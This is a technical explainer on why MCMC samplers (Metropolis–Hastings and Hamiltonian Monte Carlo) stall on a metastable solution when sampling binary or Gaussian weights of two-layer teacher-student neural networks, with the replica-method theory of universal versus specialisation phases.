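# Glassy phases and sampling failure in neural networks with binary or Gaussian weights

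## Background: sampling the weights of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the training error (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*). Bayesian training gives every possible setting a probability, based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. To predict the answer for a new input, one draws many networks from this distribution and averages their predictions.

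In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) argues for sampling the weights because the averaged prediction accounts for uncertainty about them, and because overfitting should not be a problem if the model and prior suit the task. He adds that these benefits depend on the computation being feasible.

The average runs over far too many weight settings to enumerate, so practitioners use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC program makes small random changes to the weights, under a rule which ensures that it eventually visits each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. This can take a very long time. A chain may spend all of any practical run in a poor region while most of the probability lies elsewhere. Physicists call such dynamics glassy, after window glass, a liquid whose molecules jammed before they could arrange themselves into a crystal.

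The effect shows up in a small, clean test in which a two-layer network learns from data generated by another network of the same shape. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues presented a theory of this test in January 2025, in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. They revised and extended it in October 2025, and the current version is in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. Their samplers stall on a solution that is second best according to the theory, and the time to leave it appears to grow exponentially with the size of the input.

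### The model and its posterior

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and has one layer of k hidden neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an activation function σ, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The weights of all these sums fill a matrix W with k rows and d columns, the inner weights. A second set of k weights, the readout weights v, combines the neurons into one output. With random noise on top, the label for input x is

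y = v·σ(Wx/√d)/√k + √Δ z

where z is a standard Gaussian random number and Δ is the noise level. The factors √d and √k keep the sums at an ordinary size however large the network becomes.

The prior is the distribution of the weights before seeing any data. Under the binary prior, each inner weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and under the Gaussian prior, each is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Both priors have mean 0 and variance 1, so they differ only in their higher moments.

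The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels for a given setting of the weights. Since the noise is Gaussian, an example with label y on which the network outputs λ contributes a factor proportional to exp(−(y − λ)²/2Δ). Multiplying the prior by all these factors gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data are in:

P(W | data) = P(W) exp(−E(W)) / Z, with E(W) = Σ (y − λ)² / 2Δ

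The sum runs over the n training examples, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. E is called the energy, a name from physics, where a state of energy E at fixed temperature has probability proportional to exp(−E) in suitable units. Low energy means a good fit. A small Δ makes the energy steep, because dividing the noise by ten multiplies the energy of the same misfit by ten. For Gaussian weights the prior is itself an exponential, and one usually includes it by adding half the sum of the squared weights to the energy.

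In most of their simulations, Barbier and colleagues fix the readout weights at their true values and sample only W. This does not change the error at equilibrium, because there are only k readouts and enough examples to determine them. The evidence that sampling is hard does depend on the readout values, which can all equal 1, take a few discrete values or follow a Gaussian distribution. It is much stronger for the discrete choices.

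### Teacher and student

With real data, nobody knows the true posterior average, so nobody can measure a sampler's error. The teacher-student set-up removes this difficulty. A weight matrix W⁰ drawn from the prior defines a network called the teacher. The teacher maps random Gaussian inputs to outputs, and adding noise to the outputs gives the labels. A second network, the student, receives the inputs and labels. It has the same shape as the teacher and uses the correct prior and noise level, so it lacks only W⁰. The idea is older than neural networks of this kind, and *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) explains that it applies to any problem of reconstructing a hidden signal from data.

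Because the model's assumptions match the way the data were generated, the posterior is exactly the right distribution, and the average prediction over it has the smallest mean-square error that any method can reach with those data. Barbier and colleagues call this the Bayes-optimal error, and it is a benchmark for every algorithm trained on the same examples, Bayesian or not. The match also makes the error easier to calculate, because in a large network it depends on the thousands of weights only through a few averages that barely fluctuate from one data set to the next. The most important is the overlap, the average product of matching student and teacher weights, which is 0 for no alignment and 1 for full recovery. A theory that predicts the overlaps predicts the optimal error without running any sampler. The theory relies on methods from physics that mathematicians have not fully justified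 for this model, so a disagreement between theory and simulation could in principle come from an error in either.

The calculation needs a limit in which the input dimension d, the width k = γd and the number of examples n = αd² grow together. The network has kd = γd² inner weights, so n must grow as d² to keep the number of examples per weight constant at α/γ. Researchers describe this regime as close to interpolation because the number of examples is comparable to the number of parameters.

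In several experiments, Barbier and colleagues use d = 150 and γ = 0.5, which gives a network with 75 hidden neurons and 11,250 inner weights. At a sample ratio of α = 5, the training set has 112,500 examples, ten for every weight. This setup is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but if the weights are binary, they still have 2 to the power 11,250 possible settings, a number with 3,387 digits.

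### Metropolis–Hastings

For binary weights, Barbier and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the oldest MCMC method, whose original form dates from 1953. One update works as follows.

1. Pick one of the inner weights at random and propose to flip its sign.
2. Compute ΔE, the change in energy that the flip would cause.
3. Accept the flip with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE)). Otherwise leave the weight as it is.

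The sampler therefore always accepts a flip that improves the fit and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, with a probability that falls steeply as the increase in energy grows. It accepts a flip that raises the energy by 1 about 37 times in 100, and one that raises it by 10 about 5 times in 100,000.

The rule has this form for a reason. Take two settings, A and B, that differ by one flip, and suppose that B has the higher energy by ΔE. Under the posterior, a chain is exp(ΔE) times as likely to be at A as at B. From B it always accepts the flip to A, and from A it accepts the flip to B only a fraction exp(−ΔE) of the time. The two factors cancel, so the traffic from A to B equals the traffic from B to A. Once the chain follows the posterior, it goes on following it. (The prior drops out of the calculation because every binary setting has the same prior probability.)

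Near the teacher's weights, we can estimate how much a single flip typically raises the energy. In the case above, with ReLU neurons and all readouts equal to 1, flipping one weight shifts the network's output by about 2/√(kd), or 0.019, on the half of the examples for which that neuron is active. The squares of these shifts add up to about 20 over the training set. Dividing by 2Δ gives an energy rise of about 8 ± 4 at a noise level Δ of 1.25, and about 100 ± 14 at a noise level of 0.1. The sampler can therefore move around at the higher noise level but will practically never accept a flip at the lower one. This agrees with what Barbier and colleagues found in January for ReLU and binary weights, where chains started near the teacher at low noise stayed stuck and never equilibrated.

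Each update takes little computation because a flip changes the input of only one neuron, but the sampler must check the effect on all n examples. Giving each weight in the example network one chance to flip takes about 1.3 billion checks. The number of rounds needed also varies with the amount of data. In the October experiments, some values of α required up to 500 times as many steps as others.

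### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

For Gaussian weights, there is a better method than random-walk Metropolis. Neal calls its updates "hopelessly slow" for all but toy Bayesian networks, because a chain of small undirected steps keeps doubling back. Such a chain needs about 100² = 10,000 steps to travel a distance of 100 steps. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) adds that these chains produce highly correlated samples and tend to stay near one local peak of the posterior.

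Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the chain a direction by treating the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the energy landscape. Each update simulates part of the particle's motion.

1. Draw a random momentum r for every weight from a standard Gaussian distribution. The total energy is now H = E(W) + |r|²/2, the sum of a potential and a kinetic part.
2. Simulate the motion in small "leapfrog" steps of size ε. In each step, change the momenta by −(ε/2) times the gradient of E, move the weights by ε times the momenta, then change the momenta by −(ε/2) times the new gradient.
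3. After a set number of leapfrog steps, compare H at the end with H at the start, and accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)). If the test fails, stay at the old weights.

Exact motion would conserve H, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps introduce an error, which step 3 corrects for. Neal points out that this error often oscillates within bounds along the trajectory, so the sampler can move far and still accept the end point. This is why it improves on a random walk.

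The gradient is the same one that ordinary training computes, but each leapfrog step needs it over the entire training set. Barbier and colleagues used 10 leapfrog steps per update in some experiments. In others they used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses the length of each trajectory automatically, up to a maximum of 127 or 255 steps. Larger networks need far more steps, and *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that a single HMC sample for a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

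HMC needs continuous weights. Step 2 moves every weight by a small amount in a direction that the gradient determines, but a weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot change by a small amount, and the values in between have probability zero under a binary prior. These experiments therefore use different samplers for binary and Gaussian weights. Comparisons of how hard the two cases are need care, because both the prior and the algorithm change.

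### Energy, entropy and barriers

Both algorithms are correct in the limit of infinite time. Their behavior in finite time depends on the shape of the posterior, which is determined by both energy and entropy. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of weight settings of a given kind, or of their volume if the weights are continuous.

Suppose we group all the weight settings by their overlap q with the teacher. The posterior probability of a given overlap is the number of settings that have it times the probability of a typical one. Up to a constant, the logarithm of this product is the entropy S(q) minus the energy E(q). Physicists use the opposite sign and define the free energy F(q) = E(q) − S(q), so the probability of q is proportional to exp(−F(q)). A group of settings can be likely because each of them fits the data well or because the group is large. Settings with zero overlap fit less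 well than settings close to the teacher, but there are vastly more of them.

The free energy F can have two valleys. The lower one is the equilibrium state, which holds nearly all the probability, and the higher one is a metastable state. Diamond, for example, is metastable at room temperature because it persists even though graphite has a lower free energy. In the network problem, the two valleys are the universal solution, in which the student captures only simple combinations of the teacher's weights, and the specialisation solution, in which individual student neurons line up with individual teacher neurons.

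A chain in a metastable state looks like a chain at equilibrium, because its weights keep changing and its error fluctuates around a steady value. In the frozen chain of the earlier example, by contrast, the sampler rejects every proposal and the error stays constant. Metastable plateaus also occur in other models and with other algorithms. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares HMC with three other samplers on deep networks trained on images, in a regime where the chains stay on a temporary plateau before they reach the stable state.

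Call the metastable valley A, and let B be the ridge in F that separates it from the other valley, wide enough that no single update can cross it. Suppose the chain starts at a typical point of A. Both samplers leave the posterior unchanged from step to step, so at any later step the chance that the chain is in B is at most the posterior probability of B divided by that of A. This ratio is roughly exp(−h), where h is the height of the ridge above the valley. The chance that the chain has reached B within t steps is then at most t·exp(−h), so it needs on the order of exp(h) steps to have a fair chance of escaping A and ending the plateau.

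If the height is proportional to the input dimension, h = cd for some constant c, the escape time is of order exp(cd). With c = 0.05, for example, escape takes about 150 steps at d = 100, about 22,000 at d = 200, and about 490 million at d = 400. Each doubling of d squares the escape time. Under a power law such as d³, a doubling would only multiply it by 8, and faster computers could handle much larger values of d.

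Barbier and colleagues argue from simulations that, for many teachers, the time to specialise grows as exp(cd), with a constant c below 1 that depends on the activation function. Their theory covers only the properties of trained networks, not the training process, so neither paper derives the height of the barrier.

### Barriers made of rarity

Momentum only partly solves the problem. Each weight carries on average half a unit of kinetic energy, which the particle can convert into potential energy to cross low ridges in the energy. But the ridge in the argument above is a ridge in free energy, which need not involve any high energy. It can consist of settings that fit the data perfectly well but are very rare.

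A single neuron gives an idea of how rare weights close to the teacher's are. In the example, it has 150 inner weights, which define a direction in 150-dimensional space. Its overlap with the matching teacher neuron is the cosine of the angle between their directions. A random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.08 in absolute value. The share of directions with an overlap of 0.5 or more is smaller than (1 − 0.5²)^75, which is less than one in two billion. A student that starts with no knowledge of the teacher has to move from the common directions to these rare ones.

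A better fit could in principle guide the sampler to the teacher, and near the teacher it does, but at small overlaps the effect is too weak. A rough estimate for one neuron suggests why. For small overlap q, the loss of entropy from aligning grows like dq²/2. The student can learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function without any alignment, so the gain from aligning comes only from the higher-order parts and starts as a constant times (α/γ)dq³. The loss therefore exceeds the gain at small q, and the gain exceeds the loss at larger q. Between the two regimes there is a barrier whose height is proportional to d, since both terms are. If neurons align one or a few at a time, this would give the exp(cd) scaling that the simulations suggest. This is only a sketch, and it ignores the influence of the other neurons.

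Momentum does not help HMC reach rare regions, because the simulated motion preserves volume. A cloud of particles started in some region of weights and momenta changes shape as it moves but always fills the same total volume, so a large cloud cannot fit into a small region. Only the few particles that happened to start on the right paths arrive there. Momentum does spare the chain the back-and-forth of a random walk, which can reduce 10,000 steps to 100. The exponential factor in the escape time remains, because the bound on that time assumes only that the sampler preserves the posterior and cannot jump over the ridge.

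Sampling can be hard solely because the target region is rare. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (2022) proves lower bounds on the running time of MCMC for posteriors with a single peak. These posteriors have no other local optimum to trap a chain, but MCMC still fails from a bad starting point because there are too many directions in which it can move.

### Two ways to start

A chain's starting point can therefore determine which weights it samples. Experiments in this field use two kinds of start. A random start draws the initial weights without any knowledge of the teacher, as anyone working with real data must. An informed start begins at or very near the teacher's weights W⁰.

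Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, explain why the informed start is a legitimate diagnostic. The experimenter draws the teacher weights W⁰ from the prior and then draws the data given W⁰. Drawing the data first and then the weights from the posterior given those data would produce the same joint distribution. The teacher is therefore a valid sample from the posterior, obtained without running a sampler. Piccioli et al. note that the time to equilibrium can be exponential in the number of weights or zero, depending on the start.

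Piccioli and colleagues turn this into a test. They run one chain from the teacher and another from the start of interest, and follow some quantity, such as the error, in both. The earliest time at which the second chain settles at the first chain's value is a lower bound on how long the second takes to equilibrate. The usual practice of comparing chains from different random starts is weaker, because all of them may be stuck in the same trap and agree with each other. The test works only with artificial labels, since real data have no teacher to start from. They also judge by eye when the two curves have merged.

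The teacher is a typical posterior sample with respect to quantities that do not refer to it, such as the training error. But the overlap between student and teacher starts at 1 and the test error (without noise) at 0, values that other posterior samples do not have, so both must relax before they can be used as estimates. An informed chain can relax into the specialisation solution and stay there even at sample ratios where the universal solution dominates. If the two chains disagree, at least one of them is out of equilibrium. To identify which, one must use the theory, which compares the total posterior weight of the two solutions.

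### Gibbs error and Bayes error

The experiments need a measure of how good a sampler's weights are. The natural choice is the Bayes error, the error of the prediction averaged over samples, since this is the quantity with a theoretical optimum. Computing it takes many independent samples for every data set and every value of α. The Gibbs error, which is the error of a single sample, takes much less computation. In both cases one subtracts the noise level Δ, an error that no predictor can avoid.

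At equilibrium the Gibbs error is exactly twice the Bayes error. Let λ⁰ be the teacher's output on a test input without noise, and let λ¹ and λ² be the outputs of two independent posterior samples. Write A for the average of (λ⁰)² and B for the average of λ⁰λ¹. The teacher is statistically equivalent to a posterior sample, so swapping it with a student sample leaves any average unchanged (the Nishimori identities). Hence (λ¹)² also averages to A, and λ¹λ² also averages to B. The Gibbs error is the average of (λ⁰ − λ¹)², which is A − 2B + A = 2(A − B). The Bayes error replaces λ¹ with its posterior mean, whose square averages to B, so it equals A − 2B + B = A − B.

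By the same algebra, the error of a prediction averaged over s samples is (s + 1)/s times the Bayes error, so five samples give an error 20 per cent above it. Barbier and colleagues mostly evaluate one sample on 10,000 to 100,000 test inputs, halve its error, and report this half Gibbs error as an estimate of the Bayes error.

The halving relies on teacher and student being interchangeable, which the posterior guarantees. A chain stuck in a metastable state does not sample the whole posterior, so the guarantee fails in the case of most interest. In the October paper, Barbier and colleagues assume that a metastable state behaves like an equilibrium of its own and obeys the same identities. As evidence, they show that the error on the plateaus of their HMC runs matches the theoretical prediction for the metastable solution. They also measure directly how far the chain departs from the identities,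 and find that the identities hold both on the plateau and at the end. While the chain is moving between the two, half the Gibbs error is only a proxy.

In January they had been more cautious in places. For binary-weight runs that never equilibrated, they computed the error from a longer formula that does not use the identities. To measure how long HMC takes to get past the universal solution, they tracked an overlap between student and teacher, which has a clear meaning at every step of the run.

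## Theory: why the posterior has two competing solutions

The universal and specialisation solutions are separate peaks of the posterior. The equilibrium state is the one with the larger total probability, and Barbier and colleagues compare the two probabilities using a formula with only a few unknowns.

### Splitting the activation into parts

The formula treats the simple and complex parts of the activation σ separately, and Hermite polynomials provide the split. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and each later one adds a higher power of z. They are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian variable, and in this model the input of every neuron is close to one. Almost any activation is a weighted sum of them:

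σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁He₁(z) + (μ₂/2!)He₂(z) + (μ₃/3!)He₃(z) + …

The coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of σ(z)He_ℓ(z). The constant μ₀ only shifts the output, so the formulas below leave it out. Since the polynomials are uncorrelated, the variance of σ(z) is μ₁² + μ₂²/2! + μ₃²/3! + ⋯. In January, Barbier and colleagues listed the coefficients of ReLU and ELU, its smoother relative. The other rows of this table follow from the same definition.

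| Activation | Linear share of variance | Quadratic share | Cubic and higher share | Cubic and higher variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.011 |
| ELU | 93.7% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| tanh(2z) | 83.8% | 0 | 16.2% | 0.103 |
| He₃/√6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

### What d² examples can determine

With this expansion, the output of the network becomes

λ(x) = μ₁ a·x + (μ₂/2d) Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ) + cubic and higher terms

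where a = Wᵀv/√(kd) is a list of d numbers, S = Wᵀdiag(v)W/√k is a symmetric d × d matrix, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The cubic term involves a three-dimensional array of numbers, the next term a four-dimensional one, and so on.

At d = 150 and α = 5, there are 112,500 examples to determine the 150 entries of the vector a, the 11,325 different entries of the matrix S and the 573,800 different entries of the cubic array. As d grows, the number of examples per unknown goes to infinity for a, stays constant for S and falls to zero for the cubic array. So a student can learn the linear term fully and the quadratic term partly, but it cannot learn the cubic term entry by entry.

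But the 573,800 entries of the cubic array are not independent, because they all come from the same 11,250 inner weights, as do the higher terms. A student whose neurons line up with the teacher's matches all of these terms at once. Before the neurons line up, Barbier and colleagues argue, the higher terms act on the student like additional label noise. At a noise level of 0.1, they raise the effective noise to about 0.111 for ReLU and about 0.203 for tanh(2z).

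In the universal solution, the student learns a and as much of S as the data allow, but its neurons have no overlap with individual teacher neurons. This solution is called universal because its error is the same for binary and Gaussian weights. In a large network, the eigenvalues of S have the same distribution for both. In the specialisation solution, the student's neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and the error depends on the prior over the weights.

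### Two overlaps and the error

The theory uses two overlaps to describe how far a student agrees with the teacher. The quadratic overlap R is the sum of the products of matching entries of the teacher's and student's matrices S, divided by d². Its maximum is R_max = 1 + γv̄², where v̄ is the mean readout. The neuron overlap Q(v) is the average product of matching inner weights over the neurons with readout v. A student may learn the teacher's neurons in a different order, so one renumbers its neurons to match before computing Q(v).

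These overlaps are enough even though each student neuron could overlap a little with every teacher neuron. For two neurons whose weights have overlap Ω, the average product of their outputs is the sum of μ_ℓ²Ω^ℓ/ℓ! over all orders ℓ. Two neurons that do not match have an overlap of order 1/√d. There are about k² such pairs, and the network's normalisation divides their sum by k, so their combined contribution at order ℓ is at most of order d·d^(−ℓ/2). This stays finite at ℓ = 2, which is why the quadratic term needs its own overlap. It vanishes like 1/√d at ℓ = 3 and faster at higher orders, so only matching pairs contribute from the third order on.

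If g(x) = μ₃²x³/3! + μ₄²x⁴/4! + … collects the higher orders, the Bayes error with the noise removed is

ε = (μ₂²/2)(R_max − R) + g(1) − ⟨v²g(Q(v))⟩

where the angle brackets average over the readouts. The linear term does not appear because the student knows it exactly. In the universal solution Q = 0, so the error cannot fall below g(1), the last column of the table, however large α becomes. An activation with μ₂ = 0, such as tanh, leaves the student nothing to learn between the linear term and full alignment, so its error in the universal phase is constant at g(1).

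### The free entropy, term by term

A peak with free entropy f contributes about exp(nf) to the posterior's normalising constant Z, so for large n even a small difference in f decides which peak holds nearly all the probability. For Gaussian label noise, the formula in the October paper is

f = −½ ln[2πe(Δ + ε)] + (γ/α)⟨ψ(h(v)) − ½Q(v)h(v)⟩ + (1/α)[¼(R_max − R)r + ι(τ) − ι(r + τ)]

- The term −½ ln[2πe(Δ + ε)] measures the fit. It is the average log-probability of a label under a Gaussian prediction with variance Δ + ε, and it rises as the error falls.
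- The term with ψ is the cost of restricting the inner weights to settings with overlap Q(v). The function ψ comes from a much smaller problem, in which one has to guess a single weight w from the noisy observation √h·w + ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The number h(v) is the strength of that signal, and physicists call it a conjugate field. The prior on the weights enters the formula only through ψ.
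- The term in square brackets is the cost of restricting the quadratic matrix S. The function ι(x) is the information, per d², that a noisy copy of S with signal strength x contains about S. The student gets some knowledge of S for free from its aligned neurons. The formula represents this as a noisy copy of strength τ, chosen so that someone who saw it would still have a mean-square error of 1 − ⟨v²Q(v)²⟩ about S. Only the information beyond that costs anything.

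The equilibrium values of R, r, Q and h are those at which all derivatives of f vanish. If there are several such points, the one with the largest f wins. For the signal strength of the quadratic matrix, this gives r = αμ₂²/(Δ + ε): more data and less noise make S easier to read. For activations with μ₂ = 0, the field on the neurons is

h(v) = (α/γ) v²g′(Q(v)) / (Δ + ε)

In this equation, the field and the overlap depend on each other, which allows two solutions. The function g begins with a cubic term, so g′(0) = 0 and there is no field when the overlap is zero. Without a field there is no overlap, so Q = 0 is a solution at every α, even when μ₂ is not zero. If the overlap is large, however, the field can be strong enough to sustain it.

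One solves the equations by guessing the overlaps, calculating the fields, updating the overlaps and repeating. Starting from zero gives the universal solution, and starting near 1 gives the specialisation solution where it exists. These correspond to the random and informed starts of a sampler. The specialisation transition α_sp is the largest α at which the equilibrium overlap is zero.

### Binary and Gaussian weights

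The relation between h and Q depends on the prior. For Gaussian weights, the best guess of w is a rescaled version of the observation, and the overlap is h/(1 + h). For binary weights, the best guess is a hyperbolic tangent, and the overlap is the average of tanh(√h ξ + h).

| Field h | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, Gaussian weights | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.909 |
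| Overlap, binary weights | 0.091 | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.769 | 0.931 | 0.998 |

When the field h is weak, the two priors are almost indistinguishable, because only their first few moments matter and these are equal. When h is strong, the gap to full recovery shrinks exponentially in h for binary weights, where only the sign has to be right, but only like 1/h for Gaussian weights, which are real numbers and can always be known more precisely.

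The universal solution must also fail for binary weights once α is large enough. A weight that is +1 or −1 contains at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, but the universal formula does not depend on the prior, and the information per weight that it predicts grows without limit as α increases. Barbier and colleagues made this argument in January, following their earlier work on recovering a matrix from a noisy copy.

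### A worked example

The formula becomes simple enough to solve by hand for the activation σ = He₃/√6 with Gaussian weights and all readouts equal to 1. This activation has no linear or quadratic part, so R, r and the ι terms drop out, and g(x) = x³. The relation Q = h/(1 + h) eliminates the field. What remains is a function of a single overlap q. Multiplied by α and without a constant, the free entropy is

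Φ(q) = −(α/2) ln(1 − q³/(1 + Δ)) + (γ/2)[q + ln(1 − q)]

Φ has the opposite sign to the free energy described earlier, so its peaks correspond to the free energy's valleys. Near q = 0, the first part of Φ is a gain of about αq³/2(1 + Δ) and the second is a penalty of about γq²/4, as in the rough estimate for one neuron. So q = 0 is a local maximum of Φ at every α. More data moves the point where the gain overtakes the penalty closer to zero, but never removes the universal solution.

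With γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the only maximum up to α ≈ 0.60 is at overlap q = 0. A second maximum then appears at q ≈ 0.71, initially lower than the one at zero. The two are equally high at the specialisation transition, α ≈ 0.64, where the second maximum is at q ≈ 0.86. The equilibrium error, with the noise removed, drops from 1 to about 0.37 at this transition.

At α = 1, well past the transition, Φ looks like this:

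| Overlap q | Gain from fit | Cost in weights | Φ(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | −0.0009 |
| 0.24 | 0.0063 | 0.0086 | −0.0023 |
| 0.4 | 0.0300 | 0.0277 | 0.0023 |
| 0.6 | 0.109 | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 0.313 | 0.202 | 0.111 |
| 0.966 | 0.856 | 0.604 | 0.252 |
| 0.99 | 1.069 | 0.904 | 0.165 |

The specialisation solution, at q ≈ 0.966, has an error of about 0.10, a tenth of the universal solution's. Its log-probability is higher by 0.252d², which is about 5,700 for d = 150, so it is about exp(5,700) times as probable. Yet the update rule for the overlaps converges to it only from a large enough initial overlap. From q = 0.2, the field is 0.22 and the next overlap is 0.18, and later updates shrink it to zero. From q = 0.3, the field is 0.50 and the next overlap is 0.33, which then grows to 0.966.

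The dip of 0.0023 in Φ near q = 0.24 is a sign of a barrier between the two solutions, but it does not measure the barrier's height. If it did, the height would be 0.0023d² and the escape time would grow exponentially in d², whereas the simulations suggest exponential growth in d. One reason for the mismatch is that Φ gives every neuron the same overlap, while in a real chain a few neurons can align before the others. The other is that Φ assumes two students overlap with each other as much as each does with the teacher, which holds at the solutions but not for a student moving between them. Counting directions for a single neuron shows that a small overlap q with the teacher reduces the entropy by about dq²/2, and Φ gives half of that. Φ is reliable at its maxima, but it does not describe what a sampler encounters between them.

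For binary weights, the same calculation gives a transition at α ≈ 0.29, less than half the value for Gaussian weights, and the overlap jumps from zero to almost exactly 1. Counting information gives a lower bound that matches this value. An example conveys at most ½ ln(1 + 1/Δ) = 1.20 nats about the teacher and each weight contains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so identifying the teacher takes at least 0.58 examples per weight, which corresponds to α = 0.29. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the teacher almost perfectly at about the smallest α that this bound allows. This does not settle whether an algorithm can find the teacher, a question that also arises for the binary perceptron, a single neuron with weights of ±1.

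The simple argument that q = 0 is always a local maximum requires μ₂ = 0. If the activation has a quadratic part, the ι terms add a gain that also starts at order q². The behaviour near q = 0 then depends on γ and on how much of S the student has already learned.

### Why a quadratic network with Gaussian weights never specialises

For σ(z) = z², the output depends on the weights only through the matrix S. Suppose all readouts are 1. Multiplying W from the left by any k × k rotation U leaves WᵀW unchanged, because UᵀU is the identity, so the rotated network gives the same output on every input. Under a Gaussian prior it also has the same prior probability, so the posterior density is the same at W⁰ and at all its rotated versions. A typical rotation mixes all the neurons, and the average overlap with the teacher's neurons is zero.

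This argument is from Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, which appeared in May, between the other two papers. They add that the size of the symmetry matters. The dimension of the space of rotations grows like d² (it is 2,775 for 75 neurons), so the logarithm of the number of equivalent networks is of the same order as the free entropy, and a little extra information about the teacher would not single out one of them. The conclusion is the same if some readouts are +1 and others −1, because one can still rotate the neurons within each group.

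A binary prior breaks the rotational symmetry because a rotation usually turns weights of ±1 into other numbers. Only reordering the neurons and flipping their signs keeps the weights binary. With 75 neurons, the logarithm of the number of these reorderings and sign flips is about 300, while d² is 22,500. A higher-order term in the activation also breaks the symmetry, even under a Gaussian prior, because a rotation changes the sum of the cubes of the neurons' inputs. The theory therefore predicts specialisation for binary weights with generic activations, including the purely quadratic one, and for Gaussian weights whenever the activation has a component beyond the quadratic.

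### Stronger readouts specialise first

The field h(v) is proportional to v². A neuron with a large readout has a large effect on the labels, so the data contain a stronger signal about its weights. Since the penalty for alignment is the same for every neuron, those with the largest readouts align at the smallest α.

Barbier and colleagues test this with four equally common readout values, ±1/√5 and ±3/√5. The stronger half of the neurons has v² = 1.8 and the weaker half has v² = 0.2, so the stronger half accounts for 90 per cent of the error that alignment can remove. The theory predicts two transitions, with a large improvement at the first and a small one at the second. In the He₃ example with Gaussian weights, the formula gives transitions at α ≈ 0.37 for the stronger half and α ≈ 0.92 for the weaker half, compared with a single transition at 0.64 when the readouts are equal.

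If the readouts follow a Gaussian distribution, there are no groups, and the formula gives an unlimited sequence of transitions in which weaker and weaker neurons align. Unequal readouts also make the first transition happen earlier and shrink the range of α in which both solutions coexist. With equal readouts, almost all neurons have to align together, which fits the evidence for hardness being strongest when the readouts take only a few values.

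### Where the formula comes from

Barbier and colleagues derive the formula with the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses. The free entropy is an average of ln Z over data sets, and the logarithm makes it hard to calculate. The average of a power of Z is easier, and the method exploits the identity

average of ln Z = limit of (1/s) ln(average of Zˢ) as s goes to 0

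The derivation has five steps.

1. When s is a whole number, Zˢ is the normalising constant for s students that learn independently from the same data. The teacher joins them as one more copy. Because the examples are independent, the average over data is an integral over the weights of all s + 1 networks, in which the factor for a single example appears to the power n.
2. The factor for a single example depends on the joint distribution of the s + 1 outputs on one random input. Barbier and colleagues assume that this distribution is Gaussian. The covariances of the outputs are then all one needs.
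3. The covariances depend on the weights through an infinite series of overlaps, one for each Hermite order. The argument about matching neurons reduces the series to R and Q(v).
4. One has to count the weight settings that have given overlaps. This is standard for Q(v), but R is harder. The entries of S are already quadratic in the weights, so fixing R constrains products of four weights at a time. The solution is to replace the true distribution of S, given Q, with a simpler one. The replacement is the distribution of a matrix built from Gaussian weights, tilted by an amount τ that makes its second moments agree with the true ones. The remaining integral is an average over all rotations of a matrix. Physicists know it as the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, and mathematicians have worked out the case needed here. It produces the function ι.
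5. For large d, the overlaps that contribute most dominate the integral. One assumes that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, which is called replica symmetry, and lets s go to zero.

Some of these steps lack a proof. A formula for whole numbers s may not remain valid as s goes to zero, and exchanging this limit with the limit of large d may change the result. Mathematicians have proved many replica formulas in simpler models, where the unknowns are a few vectors and not a large matrix. Replica symmetry has stronger support, with rigorous results for broad classes of problems where, as here, the student knows the correct prior and noise level.

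Everything else depends on the Gaussian hypothesis assumed in step 2. For given weights, the output is a sum of many neurons' contributions. Such sums tend to be Gaussian, but the contributions share one input, so the central limit theorem does not apply directly. Barbier and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a ReLU network with d = 300, γ = 0.5 and α = 3. They compared the moment generating function of the joint distribution of teacher and student outputs with the Gaussian prediction on a grid of 441 points, and the average relative error was 1.5 per cent. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in one setting, and the agreement between predicted and simulated errors in many others supports it indirectly.

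Researchers had used similar assumptions before, for training sets whose size is proportional to d rather than d². In those cases a network behaves like a model that is linear in its inputs, and the approach broke down near interpolation. One explanation was that the outputs stop being Gaussian there. Barbier and colleagues argue that they remain Gaussian and that only the covariance was wrong, because it left out the quadratic and higher terms.

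### What is exact and what is approximate

The authors' confidence in the formula depends on the quadratic coefficient μ₂. If μ₂ is zero, as it is for the He₃ example and for odd activations like tanh, the matrix S plays no role and only the easy part of step 4 remains. They conjecture that the theory is then exact for networks with one hidden layer, and they give a partial proof for a special case.

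If μ₂ is not zero, as for ReLU, the formula includes the replacement distribution for S, which matches the second moments of the true distribution but not necessarily its other moments. In May, Barbier and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the formula to be exact. By October, they said they could neither confirm nor rule out that it was exact.

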